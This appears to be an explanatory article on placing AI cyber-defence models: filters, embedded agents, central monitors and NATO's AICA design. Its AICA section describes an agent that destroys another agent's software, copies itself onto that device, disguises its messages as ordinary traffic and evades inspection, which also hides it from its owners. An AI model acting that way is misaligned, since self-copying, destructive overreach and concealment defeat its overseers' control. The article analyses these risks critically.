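# AI-based cyber defence: where monitoring models sit relative to the systems they protect

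## The parts of a cyber defence and the places a model can go

AI-based cyber defence uses machine-learning models to detect intrusions into computer systems and, in many designs, to stop them. Some models are small classifiers that score network traffic. Others are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can read a log file, interpret it and write commands in response. A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop, in which it reads observations, chooses an action, calls a software tool to carry it out and reads the result.

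An organisation that uses such a model has to decide where to put it. The model can filter traffic before it reaches the protected system, which may be a computer, a network or an AI agent. It can also run inside that system, or run elsewhere and analyse the records the system sends out. The decision affects what the model can observe, how fast it can act, how easily an intruder can attack it and how much damage its mistakes do.

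### Hosts, rights and an invented intrusion

A host is a computer on a network. It can be a physical machine or a virtual one, which is a simulated computer that shares its hardware with others. The network is the set of connections over which hosts exchange data. Organisations often divide their networks into segments so that a machine open to the internet cannot reach every other machine directly.

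The kernel is the core of each host's operating system. Other programs have to go through it to open a file, start another program or send data over the network, so it is a good place to record what happens on the machine. For the same reason, an intruder who controls the kernel can falsify what every other program on the host receives, including security software. An account with administrator rights ("root" on Linux) can read any file, stop any program and change any setting on the host. Ordinary programs run with narrower rights so that a flaw in one of them does not give an intruder control of the whole machine.

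Suppose a company has a web server that answers requests from the public and, behind it, a database server that holds customer records. A flaw in the web server's software lets an intruder send a specially built request that makes the software run a program of the intruder's choosing. The program has only the web software's limited rights, but it can still read a login key that an engineer left on the web server. The key is a small file that the database server accepts in place of a password. The program uses it to enter the database server, copies the records and sends them to a machine outside the company.

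The company is invented, but the attack method is common. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began by one of four routes, including attacks on public-facing applications and the misuse of valid accounts, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) sets attacking and defending agents against each other on simulated networks. One of those networks closely resembles the invented company's: two web servers with flawed software, login keys in the web software's own folder, and four database servers that accept those keys. With no defender present, the attacking agent captured all six target markers in under 30 minutes.

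Attacks by AI agents have made placement a pressing question in late 2026. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describe a 2025 campaign against about thirty organisations in which agents did 80 to 90% of the work. The AI company Anthropic, whose coding agent the attackers used, attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. On November 30, 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that it had responded to numerous incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks", software that uses language models to automate stages of an attack. The victims included federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, CISA thinks attackers are using old techniques, but faster and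 on a larger scale. The FBI reported that some intrusions with one framework, ARTEX, went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, according to Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026). Elastic, a company that sells security software, measured a shorter part of the attack and found that intruders used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection.

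### The defender's tools

A firewall is the most familiar kind of external filter, a defence outside the host that inspects traffic and lets it through or blocks it. It sits between two parts of a network, often between an organisation and the internet, and applies a set of rules. Simple rules use the traffic's source address and the service it is meant for; more elaborate firewalls also inspect the content. In the invented intrusion, simple rules would not stop the first step, because the intruder's request arrives at the same public address as every customer's. They could stop the last step if they barred the database server from sending data to the internet.

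A sensor is software that records events, such as a program starting or a file changing, and passes them on. Some sensors run on hosts and others watch the network. InformIT's *Introduction to Network-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* describes two modes for network sensors. Traffic must pass through an inline sensor, while a passive sensor reads a copy. Passive sensors are more common, and the main reason to use an inline one is to block attacks. The same distinction applies to monitors of every kind. An inline monitor must decide before an event proceeds, while an out-of-band monitor reads a copy as the event goes ahead. An inline monitor must also be set either to fail open, letting everything through when it breaks down, or to fail closed, stopping everything.

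Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is security software on a host that combines a sensor with a means of action. It records activity, raises alerts, and can stop programs or cut the host off from the network. On the invented web server, EDR could record the web software starting an unfamiliar program and kill that program.

The security log store, which practitioners call a SIEM (security information and event management), is the central database where an organisation collects and searches its security records. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), issued with US and other partners, describes a store that also compares records from many sources against rules and a baseline of normal activity, and raises alerts about departures from them. Moving logs off the host also protects them from intruders who alter or delete local records to hide their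 activity. CISA's November alert advised organisations to keep the central copy on a separate, tamper-protected platform.

### From scripts to agents

Defences that act without human approval, such as firewalls that block traffic, have existed for decades. A bulletin from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2007) already described systems that detect and stop harmful incidents as essential to security at nearly every organisation. Platforms known as SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) added scripted responses. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, these platforms carry out a "playbook", a list of actions that people have written in advance for a given kind of event. A playbook might quarantine a machine, block traffic or revoke a login.

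But a rule covers only events that somebody foresaw. In the invented intrusion, each recorded event could be innocent. The web software starts a program it has not started before, which might be an update. The database server accepts a valid key, as it should. A large transfer leaves the network, as it would during a backup. A rule that fires on any one of these will raise many false alarms, and a rule that fires on the combination exists only if an engineer anticipated that combination.

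A language-model agent, by contrast, can read all three records despite their different formats, search the log store to learn whether that key has ever been used from that machine before, and examine the unfamiliar program. It can then choose whether to kill the program, cancel the key, or disconnect the database server, which would also stop the company's sales. Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI practice at the technology firm Dariel, told IT-Online that generative AI enables security systems that already acted by themselves to read context, combine evidence from several sources and choose between possible actions.

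The defending agents that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues built work this way. They repeatedly check system logs and network traffic for signs of attack, such as failed logins, scans for open services or programs that should not be running. When they find one, the language model chooses among adding firewall rules, stopping a process, changing credentials, isolating a host and setting up a decoy service. Because a language model makes the choice, the same evidence can lead to different responses on different occasions, which is not true of a playbook. Reading this data also exposes the model to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text written so that the model will take it for an instruction.

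The case for letting such an agent act, not just advise, rests largely on the delay between an alert and a response. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, observes in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a working system offline can still take an hour. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, the NCSC expects agentic defence to become the best answer to automated attacks, but it thinks such programmes need time to mature and wants organisations to put basic security first.

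### Three separate questions

Phrases such as "on the host" and "in the cloud" do not distinguish between where the data is collected, where the model runs, and where its decisions take effect. These can be different places within one defence. In the invented intrusion, a sensor on the web server could record the unfamiliar program, a model on a separate machine could assess the record, and the company's account system could cancel the stolen key.

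Sensors can collect data at the edge of the network, on the hosts or in both places. A well-placed model cannot make up for missing sensors. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an organisation that gathers logs from only ten of its twelve directory servers, the machines that manage accounts and logins, so its log store contains no events from the other two.

A language-model agent has two parts, a loop and a model, which can run in different places. The loop, which gathers observations, holds the credentials and issues commands, can run on the protected host while the model runs in a provider's data centre. An intruder who takes over the host can then stop the loop or feed it false data, but has no direct control over the model. An agent whose loop runs on the protected host is still an embedded agent, because it observes and acts from that machine.

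The enforcement point is where a decision to allow, block or change something takes effect. It may be a firewall, the EDR software on a host or the system that manages accounts. Designers have long kept it separate from the component that makes the decision. One example is "zero trust" security, which requires a system to check each request wherever it comes from. As CyberDefenders' *Zero Trust Architecture* explains, the relevant NIST standard has one component decide whether to allow a connection and another open or close it. The drawback of separation is that the decision needs a path back to the machine concerned. The Australian guidance suggests placing the log store in an isolated zone that only lets logs in, but warns that a response platform there may have fewer ways to act. Sometimes the output is just a message to an analyst. The NCSC advises defenders to automate the lowest-risk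 actions first, and ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* notes that these often consist of advising a person.

### Four arrangements

Most proposals for placing a model come down to four arrangements or some mixture of them.

| Arrangement | Where data is collected | Where the model runs | Where decisions take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| External filter | In traffic on its way to or from the host | On the filter, or on a machine that the filter consults | At the filter |
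| Embedded agent | On the host it protects | On that host, though the model's computation may happen elsewhere | On that host |
| Central monitor | On many hosts, through sensors | On a separate machine | Through connected tools such as EDR, a firewall or the account system, or through an analyst |
| Central agent with administrator access | On every host, through sensors and the agent's own logins | On a separate machine | On every host, through the agent's own commands |

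An external filter at the edge of the invented company's network can intervene when the malicious request comes in and again when the records go out. An embedded agent on the web server could kill the intruder's program, but the database server would need a separate agent. The choice between host and network defences is older than language models. In *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection*, Garfinkel and Rosenblum (2003) wrote that a monitor on the host has a good view of the host but is easy to attack, while one on the network is safer but has a poor view of the host.

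A central monitor receives records from both servers and can connect the strange program on one with the login on the other. It can respond only through other tools, and only as far as those tools permit. A central agent with administrator access may run on the same machine as the monitor, but it can log in to the web server, delete the stored key, repair the flaw and then do the same on every other host. The two differ in reach, which is the set of hosts and actions that a defender's access rights cover, wherever the defender runs.

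A defender's reach (the hosts it can act on) is easy to confuse with its location (where it runs), even in careful experiments. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compare three strategies: one agent on a single host at a critical point in the network, one agent on every host, and one agent on a management machine with root access to all of them. As described, the first two use embedded agents and the third uses a central agent with administrator access. But they also say the defending agents ran on separate virtual machines. If that is true of all three strategies, "one agent on every host" describes which host each agent was responsible for, and the experiment compares reach more than location.

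## The case for filtering from outside

An external filter has a limited view of the host, but it is protected from an intruder who takes the host over. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much the filter can infer from traffic and whether a language model can improve its decisions without delaying that traffic.

### How a filter reaches a decision

Data crosses a network in small blocks called packets. Each packet carries a source address, a destination address and a port number, which identifies the service it is meant for. The simplest firewall compares these fields with a list of rules and applies the first rule that matches. For the invented company, one rule could admit anyone to the web server's public port, a second could let the web server reach the port where the database answers queries, and a last rule could drop every other packet.

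Such rules check each packet on its own. A firewall that tracks connections also keeps a table of the exchanges in progress. When a host opens a connection, the firewall records both addresses and both ports, then admits only replies that match an entry in the table. The company can therefore block the database server from starting a connection to the internet while still allowing it to answer the web server.

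Content inspection goes further by reassembling the packets into a complete request and searching it for signs of attack. This works only where the filter can read the request unencrypted. A web application firewall does this for web traffic. *Rethinking Web Application Firewalls* (Brandner, 2026) describes how ModSecurity, a common open-source firewall, applies its rules. Each rule extracts part of the request, such as a header or a form field, tests it against a pattern, and takes an action if the pattern matches. One rule's result can also change how later rules behave. The standard open rule set, the OWASP Core Rule Set, has about 700 rules. Matches add points to a score, and by default one match with a critical rule is enough to block the request. Brandner found that this processing added an average of 4.6 milliseconds per request and made a very simple web service more than six times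 slower. Most of the added time went to tracking how the rules affect one another.

Learned classifiers replace hand-written patterns with statistics. They usually work on flow records, which summarise a connection by its duration, packets and bytes in each direction, and similar features. A classifier trains on records that people have labelled as normal or as attacks, and learns which combinations of features separate the two. It can then score new records quickly. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports 8.6 to 37.3 microseconds per record on one processor core. But a flow record is often complete only when the connection ends, so the classifier may not score it until after the data has gone through.

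### Why defenders put filters outside

The oldest argument is the isolation that Garfinkel and Rosenblum described: a monitor in the network keeps working after an intruder has taken over the host. In the invented intrusion, administrator rights on the database server would let the intruder shut down the EDR software there, but they would not lift the firewall's ban on outgoing connections. (Firewalls have exploitable flaws of their own, but the intruder would need to find one.)

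The second advantage is that one device can protect every host behind it, including printers, cameras, industrial controllers and old servers that cannot run security software, as well as machines the security team has forgotten. However, Garfinkel and Rosenblum point out that a network monitor often cannot fail closed (block all traffic when it fails), because that would cut off every host on the link.

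Fixed rules are also easy to test, because a rule gives the same answer to the same request every time. An engineer can replay recorded traffic through a new rule set and count the legitimate requests it would block. *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) reports a replay test with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library that became public in December 2021. The test used a version of the Core Rule Set from June 2021, before its developers could have known of the flaw. That version blocked every Log4Shell attack that arrived in a request parameter, because an older rule against shell commands happened to match the same characters. It also blocked 2.4% of legitimate requests. With the attack text in a header, which that rule did not read, it blocked only 2% of the attacks. The 2026 release blocked them in every position tested. Fixed rules can therefore have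 large gaps, but engineers can find a gap, close it and check that it stays closed.

### Where a language model can enter

A language model can write a filter's rules before any traffic arrives. This keeps the advantages of a fixed filter, because people can test the rules and the model adds no delay. The results so far are modest. In *Verification-Guided Specification Synthesis with Large Language Models for Intrusion Detection Rules* (2026), a model writes a specification, which a compiler turns into rules for the intrusion detector Suricata. The rules caught 81.5% of attacks without a false alarm, but the test used the same attack recordings that the system had used to make the rules, so it gives no evidence about new attacks.

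*WAPP* (2026) compares a language model with a statistical method on a different task, writing policies that describe legitimate input to a web application and reject the rest. The model's policies were more tolerant of unusual but harmless input, wrongly rejecting 13% of it on one test application, against 42.5% for the statistical method. But they were not clearly better at blocking attacks, and the developers kept the statistical method as the default. For email, *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (2025) found that model-written rules were narrower than those of human experts, with fewer hits and fewer false alarms. That comparison was uneven, because the model wrote each rule to address a single malicious message. *GenTI* (2026) criticises earlier work more broadly for mostly regenerating variants of existing rules. On this evidence, models can save rule writers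 some labour, but it is much less clear that they can anticipate attacks the writers have missed.

A model can also read copies of the traffic out-of-band. *Jev-IDS* (Severo, Quincozes and Dias, 2026) proposes this for Jev, a hosted model released in September 2026 that returns a probability instead of writing text. A sensor puts flow records in a queue and Jev scores them one at a time, while network traffic continues without waiting for the scores. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) applied the same principle to logs from a simulated company that produced about 415,000 events a day. Each call to a language model took between 0.9 and 6 seconds, but it delayed only the alert under review. The drawback is that the attack has already reached its target by the time the model responds.

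The third option is to have the model judge requests inline. It is the only one in which the model itself can stop an attack at the filter, but it is limited by time.

### The arithmetic of inline use

The average number of model calls in progress equals the rate at which requests arrive multiplied by the time each call takes. Suppose a large service receives 100,000 requests a second and a call takes half a second:

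100,000 × 0.5 = 50,000 calls at once

If a cheap first stage clears 99% of requests and passes on the remaining 1%, the model receives 1,000 a second:

1,000 × 0.5 = 500 calls at once

The average delay across all traffic falls from 500 milliseconds to 5, about what Brandner measured for the rule set alone, although the 1% of requests that the model screens still wait the full half-second. At the $25.59 per million requests that Kisielewicz and colleagues calculated for Jev, screening everything would cost about $221,000 a day, and screening 1% about $2,200. Half a second is optimistic for a model that writes its answer. Severo and colleagues measured between 2 and 2.7 seconds for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. At that speed, at least 2,000 calls would be in progress at once, even with the first stage in place.

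The system then depends on the first stage to place attacks, including new kinds, among the most suspicious 1% of requests, because the model never examines the rest. Kisielewicz and colleagues tested various first stages by inserting attacks from seven families into real browsing requests. They held one family at a time out of the training data to imitate a new kind of attack. One first stage was ModernBERT, a small text classifier that answers in about 21 milliseconds. When allowed to pass on 5% of legitimate traffic, it also passed on 99.8% of path traversal attacks, which try to reach files outside a website's own folders. When the researchers left path traversal out of its training, that figure fell to 55%, or to 35% if it could pass on only 1% of legitimate traffic. ModernBERT made many of these errors with high confidence, giving over half of the unfamiliar attacks less than a 5% probability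 of being attacks.

Jev did far better. With the 1% allowance, it missed at most 2.5% of the attacks in any family, though its undisclosed training data may have included these public attacks. But Jev takes about 0.3 seconds per request, which is too slow for a fast first stage. Kisielewicz and colleagues conclude that hosted models of this type are better suited to analysing copied traffic than to running inline.

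They also tried a compromise in which the Core Rule Set screens all traffic and forwards the most suspicious fifth to Jev. With a 5% allowance overall, this pair caught at least 89% of every older attack family. On 423 exploits for flaws from 2025 and 2026, it caught 73%, while Jev alone caught 98%. Jev also flagged 37% of harmless requests made to resemble those exploits, so some of its success came from recognising their general shape. The pair did worst on attacks that bypass a login, catching only 29%. Most of these attacks contain no suspicious text, and the rule set gave 80% of them a score of zero. A better second-stage model would not have helped, because the rule set would not have forwarded them.

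An attacker can also try to overload the second stage. In testing, Clef, a similar model from Cloudflare, flagged 97% of harmless requests that had about 3,000 meaningless characters added to them. If Clef were the first stage, a thousand such requests a second, or 1% of the traffic in the example, would use up all of the second stage's capacity. The operator would then have to let doubtful requests through or make customers wait.

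### Tests on traffic and web requests

The delay might be worth accepting if language models were much better at judging traffic than the tools they would assist. *Are We Shooting Flies with Cannons?* (Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2026) and *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (Atif and Ali, 2026) compared language models with XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, on flow records, which are mostly numbers. Web requests are text, which ought to suit a language model better. *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent Chinese models on requests to deliberately vulnerable practice sites. In the table, F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on attacks and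 on normal traffic, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Test | Data | Language model | Conventional baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani | 5G flow records (300 for the language model) | Mistral-7B: balanced accuracy 0.67; 10 s on a local processor | XGBoost: 0.99; 0.5 microseconds |
| Atif and Ali | Flow records, trained and tested on the same network | Fine-tuned RoBERTa: F1 0.994; about 100 records a second | XGBoost: F1 0.997; about a million a second |
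| Severo and colleagues | 2,000 flow records from the NSL-KDD collection | Gemini 3.6 Flash, given five examples: F1 0.88; 2.4 s | Random forest (many decision trees), fully trained: F1 0.77 |
| Sun and colleagues | 117 attacks and 75 legitimate web requests | Four 2026 models: 95–98% of attacks caught, 28–40% false alarms | Core Rule Set: 97% caught, 20% false alarms |
| Kisielewicz and colleagues | Browsing requests with inserted attacks, 5% allowance | Clef, built on a Qwen language model: 98–100% of each family caught; 0.4 s | Core Rule Set: 81–100% of each family caught |

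There is little reason to use a language model on flow records. Mistral-7B and RoBERTa are small and old, so their results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, but the gap in speed is very large. Gemini, the only recent general-purpose model in this group, caught 71% of attacks of unfamiliar types, compared with 26% for the random forest baseline. However, part of that lead comes from where the researchers set the alarm threshold, since by another measure the forest ranked attacks above normal traffic about as well as Gemini did. Severo and colleagues also acknowledge that the NSL-KDD dataset does not reflect current traffic.

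Atif and Ali's other experiments show that a filter's score on the network where it was trained is a poor guide to how it will do elsewhere, which is a reason for caution about all such comparisons. When the researchers trained both models on one network and tested them on another, each caught 87% of attacks, but XGBoost raised false alarms on 27% of normal records and RoBERTa on 78%. When they swapped the two networks, both models missed about 96% of attacks. RoBERTa did better than XGBoost when the researchers altered attack records to resemble normal ones. With each attack record moved halfway towards the normal average, RoBERTa's F1 was 0.94 and XGBoost's was 0.77.

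Language models do better on web requests, but their results depend on how the operator uses them. The four models in Sun and colleagues' test caught about as many attacks as the rule set but raised more false alarms. They also tended to overrate the severity of what they read. Clef did much better in its test, but it is a purpose-built classifier, and the researchers had set its threshold to fit a fixed allowance of false alarms. Blocking every request that a general-purpose model calls an attack would be a bad way to run a filter.

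### Fixed defences and the intruder already inside

Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, thinks defenders should not answer AI attacks with AI at all. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*, which he published in September 2026, cites figures from the security company CrowdStrike showing that in 2025 intruders took an average of 29 minutes to get from their first foothold to another machine or to higher privileges, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. Faster triage by an AI analyst does little to shorten the delay Florian Roth described between an alert and the decision to act. A measure that removes the intruder's route is in place before the attack starts, so it works however fast the attacker is.

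This supports fixed rules more than it supports any one location. Hutchins recommends firewall rules between parts of a network because most staff machines rarely need to communicate directly. But many of the other recommendations apply on the host, such as storing login secrets where an intruder on the machine cannot read them, giving every machine a different administrator password, and having EDR quarantine a machine automatically after certain alerts. The article also says the best defences are always inside the network.

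One of its premises, Hutchins's claim that AI-automated attacks are extremely rare, is now outdated. In November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC added that the attackers were not exploiting any new weaknesses, so the case for prevention still largely holds.

The main objection to external filtering is that an intruder already inside the network may never cross the filter. Once somebody opens a malicious attachment, or an attacker logs in with a stolen password, the important traffic runs between internal machines. In the hypothetical intrusion, the login from the web server to the database server would never reach a firewall at the edge of the network.

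The usual defence is to divide the network into zones and filter the traffic between them. The company could put the web server, the database server, staff computers and a management machine for its engineers in separate zones. The filters would block everything except a short list of connections. The web server could send queries to the database server, but only the management machine could log in to it. The stolen key would still be valid, but the intruder could not use it from the web server.

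Zones also make it easier for a model to keep up with traffic. If twenty login attempts a minute cross an internal boundary and each model call takes half a second, the calls take up only about ten seconds of every minute, so a language model could review every attempt inline. None of the tests in the table covered a model in that position.

Filters don't inspect traffic within a zone, so an intruder in a large zone can reach many machines without passing through one. Smaller zones reduce this risk but need many more rules, which engineers have to revise whenever an application changes. Intruders can also misuse permitted connections. An intruder who controls the web software can request customer records through its usual database connection and send them out as ordinary web pages. A filter might detect an unusual volume of traffic, but if the intruder takes the records slowly, the clearest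 evidence is the unfamiliar program on the web server that is making the requests.

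## The case for an agent inside the system

An agent on the web server could examine the unfamiliar program directly, checking the file it came from, the account it runs under and the connections it opens. The fullest argument for putting a defender inside the system it protects comes from a NATO research group that worked from 2016 to 2019 on protecting military vehicles. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) describes the group's design, AICA.

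### The premises

Kott and colleagues consider a single vehicle, ship or drone with one or more computers on board. They assume that malware will get in, citing a US government audit that found serious flaws in nearly all the major weapons programmes tested between 2012 and 2017. They also assume that the vehicle will often be out of contact, and so beyond the reach of central monitoring, because the enemy is jamming its radio or the crew is keeping radio silence to avoid detection. Finally, they assume that nobody on board can take over the monitoring, since a drone has no crew and a crew in combat has neither the training nor the time to hunt for malware.

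They conclude that software on the vehicle has to find and defeat the malware, mostly without help.

### How the agent works

AICA has five main functions. The first, sensing and world state identification, gathers logs, performance measurements and network traffic, and checks the agent's own memory for tampering. It cleans the data because an intruder may feed the agent false records. It then compares the data with a model of normal operation, and classifies programs and files as friend or foe. Kott and colleagues think such a model is attainable because most army systems have precisely defined operating parameters.

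Planning relies on two functions. The first, *f*ₐ(*s*), returns the actions available in the current state *s*. The second, *f*w(*s*, *a*), returns the states that might follow if the agent takes action *a*. Suppose a vehicle is in combat, a system file has changed and the agent detects an unfamiliar radio transmission. The available actions might be to do nothing, shut down one radio or shut down the whole computer system. The second function might predict a weapon malfunction after the radio is shut down. The agent builds a tree of possible futures by applying the two functions in turn. With ten actions and three possible outcomes for each, four rounds of planning give 30⁴, or 810,000, branches, so the agent has to discard most of them unexplored.

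The agent then scores the surviving plans against its goals, whose weights depend on the situation. If the vehicle is parked at base and the attack is familiar and will probably fail, the agent can plant a fake password file to help identify the attacker. In combat, it takes one of the first available plans, such as restoring the changed file from a backup.

As it carries out a plan, the agent checks whether each action was completed and whether it had the intended effect. If either check fails, the agent adjusts the plan.

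The collaboration function lets agents on different computers warn each other. In one example, malware enters a vehicle's main control computer from infected maintenance equipment and starts scanning for other systems. The agent on that computer warns the others, so the radio system's agent is already blocking configuration changes when the malware arrives.

Learning is the least settled part of the design. An agent could learn and change its behaviour during a mission, record what it encounters for later study, or rely entirely on databases that engineers load beforehand.

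### Twenty-eight seconds

The worked example comes from *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* (De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott, 2019), and the AICA report reprints it as "Twenty-Eight Seconds in the Life of an AICA". Three friendly agents, Blue-17, Blue-19 and Blue-23, each guard one device, such as a phone. Red-35 is malware on Blue-17's device. The times are invented and only show the order of events.

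| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Blue-17 is monitoring network traffic and logs |
| 0.1 | Red-35 enters the device unnoticed |
| 0.2 | Red-35 begins to act, and Blue-17 detects suspicious activity |
| 0.22 | Blue-17 asks its command centre for instructions |
| 3 | Having had no answer, Blue-17 asks Blue-19 and Blue-23 |
| 10 | Blue-17 stops waiting |
| 12 | Blue-17 blocks or redirects Red-35's communications |
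| 23 | A late reply arrives from Blue-23 with an invalid signature |
| 28 | Blue-17 quarantines or destroys Blue-23's software |
| 28.3 | Blue-17 installs a copy of itself on Blue-23's device |

Blue-17 spends nearly ten of the first twelve seconds waiting for a second assessment because its confidence in its own is low. An agent that skipped this step would be much faster but would act on more false alarms.

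The last three steps are harder to justify. An invalid signature shows that something is wrong with the message, but not that Blue-23 is compromised. An intruder who forged a reply in Blue-23's name would also produce an invalid signature, and could trick Blue-17 into wiping a healthy defender.

### Limits, risks and hiding

Those steps are also hard to reconcile with the main report, in which Kott and colleagues allow destructive actions, such as deleting software, only on the computer where the agent resides and only under rules of engagement. The agent may copy itself to another friendly computer only in exceptional circumstances that its operators have specified. Whenever a link exists, a remote controller must be able to observe the agent, redirect it and update its software.

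They do not expect the agent to keep intruders out in most cases, and they admit that it may "break" the computer it defends or destroy important data. They accept these risks because the alternative in military use may be death or destruction at the hands of the enemy, a justification that the operator of a web shop could not give.

The agent also has to hide, because malware that knows about it will try to destroy it. An intruder who controls the kernel may notice the agent's requests for data, so Kott and colleagues suggest that a stealthy agent take readings only when it needs them. They acknowledge that this can cut it off from outside orders. In the 28-second scenario, the agent encrypts its messages, splits them into small pieces and mixes them with ordinary traffic. Malware uses similar methods, so the owner's security team would have trouble telling the two apart.

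The agent is also harder to inspect. It is designed to check whether it is running in a virtual machine or a debugger, a tool for stepping through a program, so that an enemy cannot easily analyse it. But the people who have to approve the agent would use the same tools to inspect it. Kott and colleagues require the agent to send its controller evidence that it can be trusted on request, and propose a security chip that records a fingerprint of the software. Existing chips do this only when the machine starts, so they would not reveal later tampering.

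To address some of these problems, De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott, who are among the strongest advocates of an agent on the device, propose running it outside the protected operating system rather than as an ordinary program, with hardware keeping the two apart. Malware in the operating system could then neither detect the agent nor falsify what it reads, but the agent could still inspect files, which a monitor on the network cannot do. If the separation held, there would be less need for concealment techniques that also hide the agent from its owner.

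### The 2021 prototype

In *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (2018), the NATO group planned a basic prototype for 2019. The group had not yet addressed how to fit the agent into military computers with little spare capacity. An international working group continued the project and built a prototype in 2021, using open-source software. In a small number of scenarios, the prototype could respond to an indication of an attack with a defensive action. It ran as several separate software packages at once, which could be too much for a drone's computer.

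The prototype, built by Argonne National Laboratory, contained no AI. Prieto and Blakely (2023), who both work at the laboratory, wrote in *Proposed Uses of Generative AI in a Cybersecurity-Focused Soar Agent* that its decision engine contained only fixed rules and that it was more a research environment than a working agent. The prototype showed that engineers could connect the parts that lead from incoming data to a defensive action. It could not show that an agent can plan an effective defence against an attack it has not seen before, and the case for an agent inside the system depends on that ability.

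A 2022 NATO exercise tested the prototype with human teams. Blakely, Billings and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise*, gave it to three of six teams, chosen at random, each with a simulated power grid to keep running. According to Argonne National Laboratory, it helped those teams understand the attacks and advised them on next steps. Blakely and colleagues found that its automated responses and its interaction with operators needed more work. With three teams in each group, only a very large effect would have been convincing, and advising a human team is very different from defending a drone alone.

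### What a language model changes

The builders of an AICA must supply its two planning functions, either as rules or as trained networks. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025), in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, point out that earlier automated planners needed an accurate simulator of the system under attack, which is rarely available. CAGE-2, a standard research simulator, covers only about 20 attacks and countermeasures. A language model can perform both functions by reading the logs, proposing actions that nobody listed in advance and predicting what each would do.

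Hammar and colleagues started with a model of 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. This is small by current standards. They trained it further on 68,000 incidents paired with suitable responses. The model tracks recovery through six yes-or-no questions, such as whether the attack has stopped spreading and whether services are running again. At each step it proposes three actions, simulates the rest of the recovery three times for each, and picks the action with the shortest average recovery:

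estimated steps for an action = 1 + average number of further steps predicted

The model generates *N* suggestions and predicts their outcomes to filter out useless ones. If each suggestion is independently useless with probability *h*, the probability that all *N* are useless is *h*ᴺ. With *h* = 0.2 and *N* = 3, that is 0.8%. But the filter works only if the model predicts outcomes well enough to identify the good suggestion, and the same model both generates and evaluates the suggestions. In tests, useless actions became rarer as *N* rose, but much more slowly than the formula predicts. Hammar and colleagues partly attribute this to running only three simulations per action.

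On logs from 25 incidents, 8.4% of the agent's chosen actions were ineffective and 3% of recoveries failed. These results were slightly better than those of much larger models from mid-2025. The evaluation compared written plans with reference answers, so no attacker was reacting to the defence.

They also removed parts of the method one at a time, which gives a rough idea of what a defender loses when it is cut off. Without online threat information, the average recovery score rose from 13.5 to 14.7 steps (unnecessary actions count double). Without the planning stage, it rose to 20.9. This suggests that an isolated agent can do without fresh threat information more easily than without the computing power for planning.

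The method's procedure requires about 100 calls to the model before the first action of a six-step recovery. If each call took two seconds and they ran one after another, this planning would take over three minutes. Hammar and colleagues found that spreading the work over several graphics processors keeps the time almost constant as the number of candidate actions grows, but a vehicle may not have several.

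*In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) describes a system closer to AICA. One 14-billion-parameter model estimates the state of the network and the attacker's tactics, plans the response and writes it. When new alerts differ from its predictions, the system revises its estimate of the tactics. However, it uses GPT-5.2, a much larger hosted model, for that revision, and an agent without a connection could not reach it.

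Memory is less of an obstacle than it was. A 14-billion-parameter model takes up 28 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per parameter, but only 7 when compressed to 4 bits. *Small Language Model enabled Autonomous agent for Language-Conditioned Cognitive Radar* (2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter model, also at 4 bits, that runs locally and calls software tools in a loop. Its developers consider it compact enough for small embedded computers such as Nvidia's Jetson boards. This shows that an agent of this size can fit on such hardware, but the application is radar, so it doesn't show that the agent can defend the hardware. A program that occupies several gigabytes and keeps a graphics processor busy will also be hard to hide from malware. Kott and colleagues listed memory and processing needs as risks to stealth years before anyone proposed embedding a model this large.

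Language models also make the agent's choices harder to predict. Hammar and colleagues let an action take any form, from a single command to a whole procedure. In most cases, they recommend that a person check the action before the agent takes it, but no one is available to do this on AICA's vehicle. Designers can limit the model to a fixed list of actions, as *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) does for a defender of company networks, but the agent then loses some of the generality that made a language model attractive.

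### Where the premises hold

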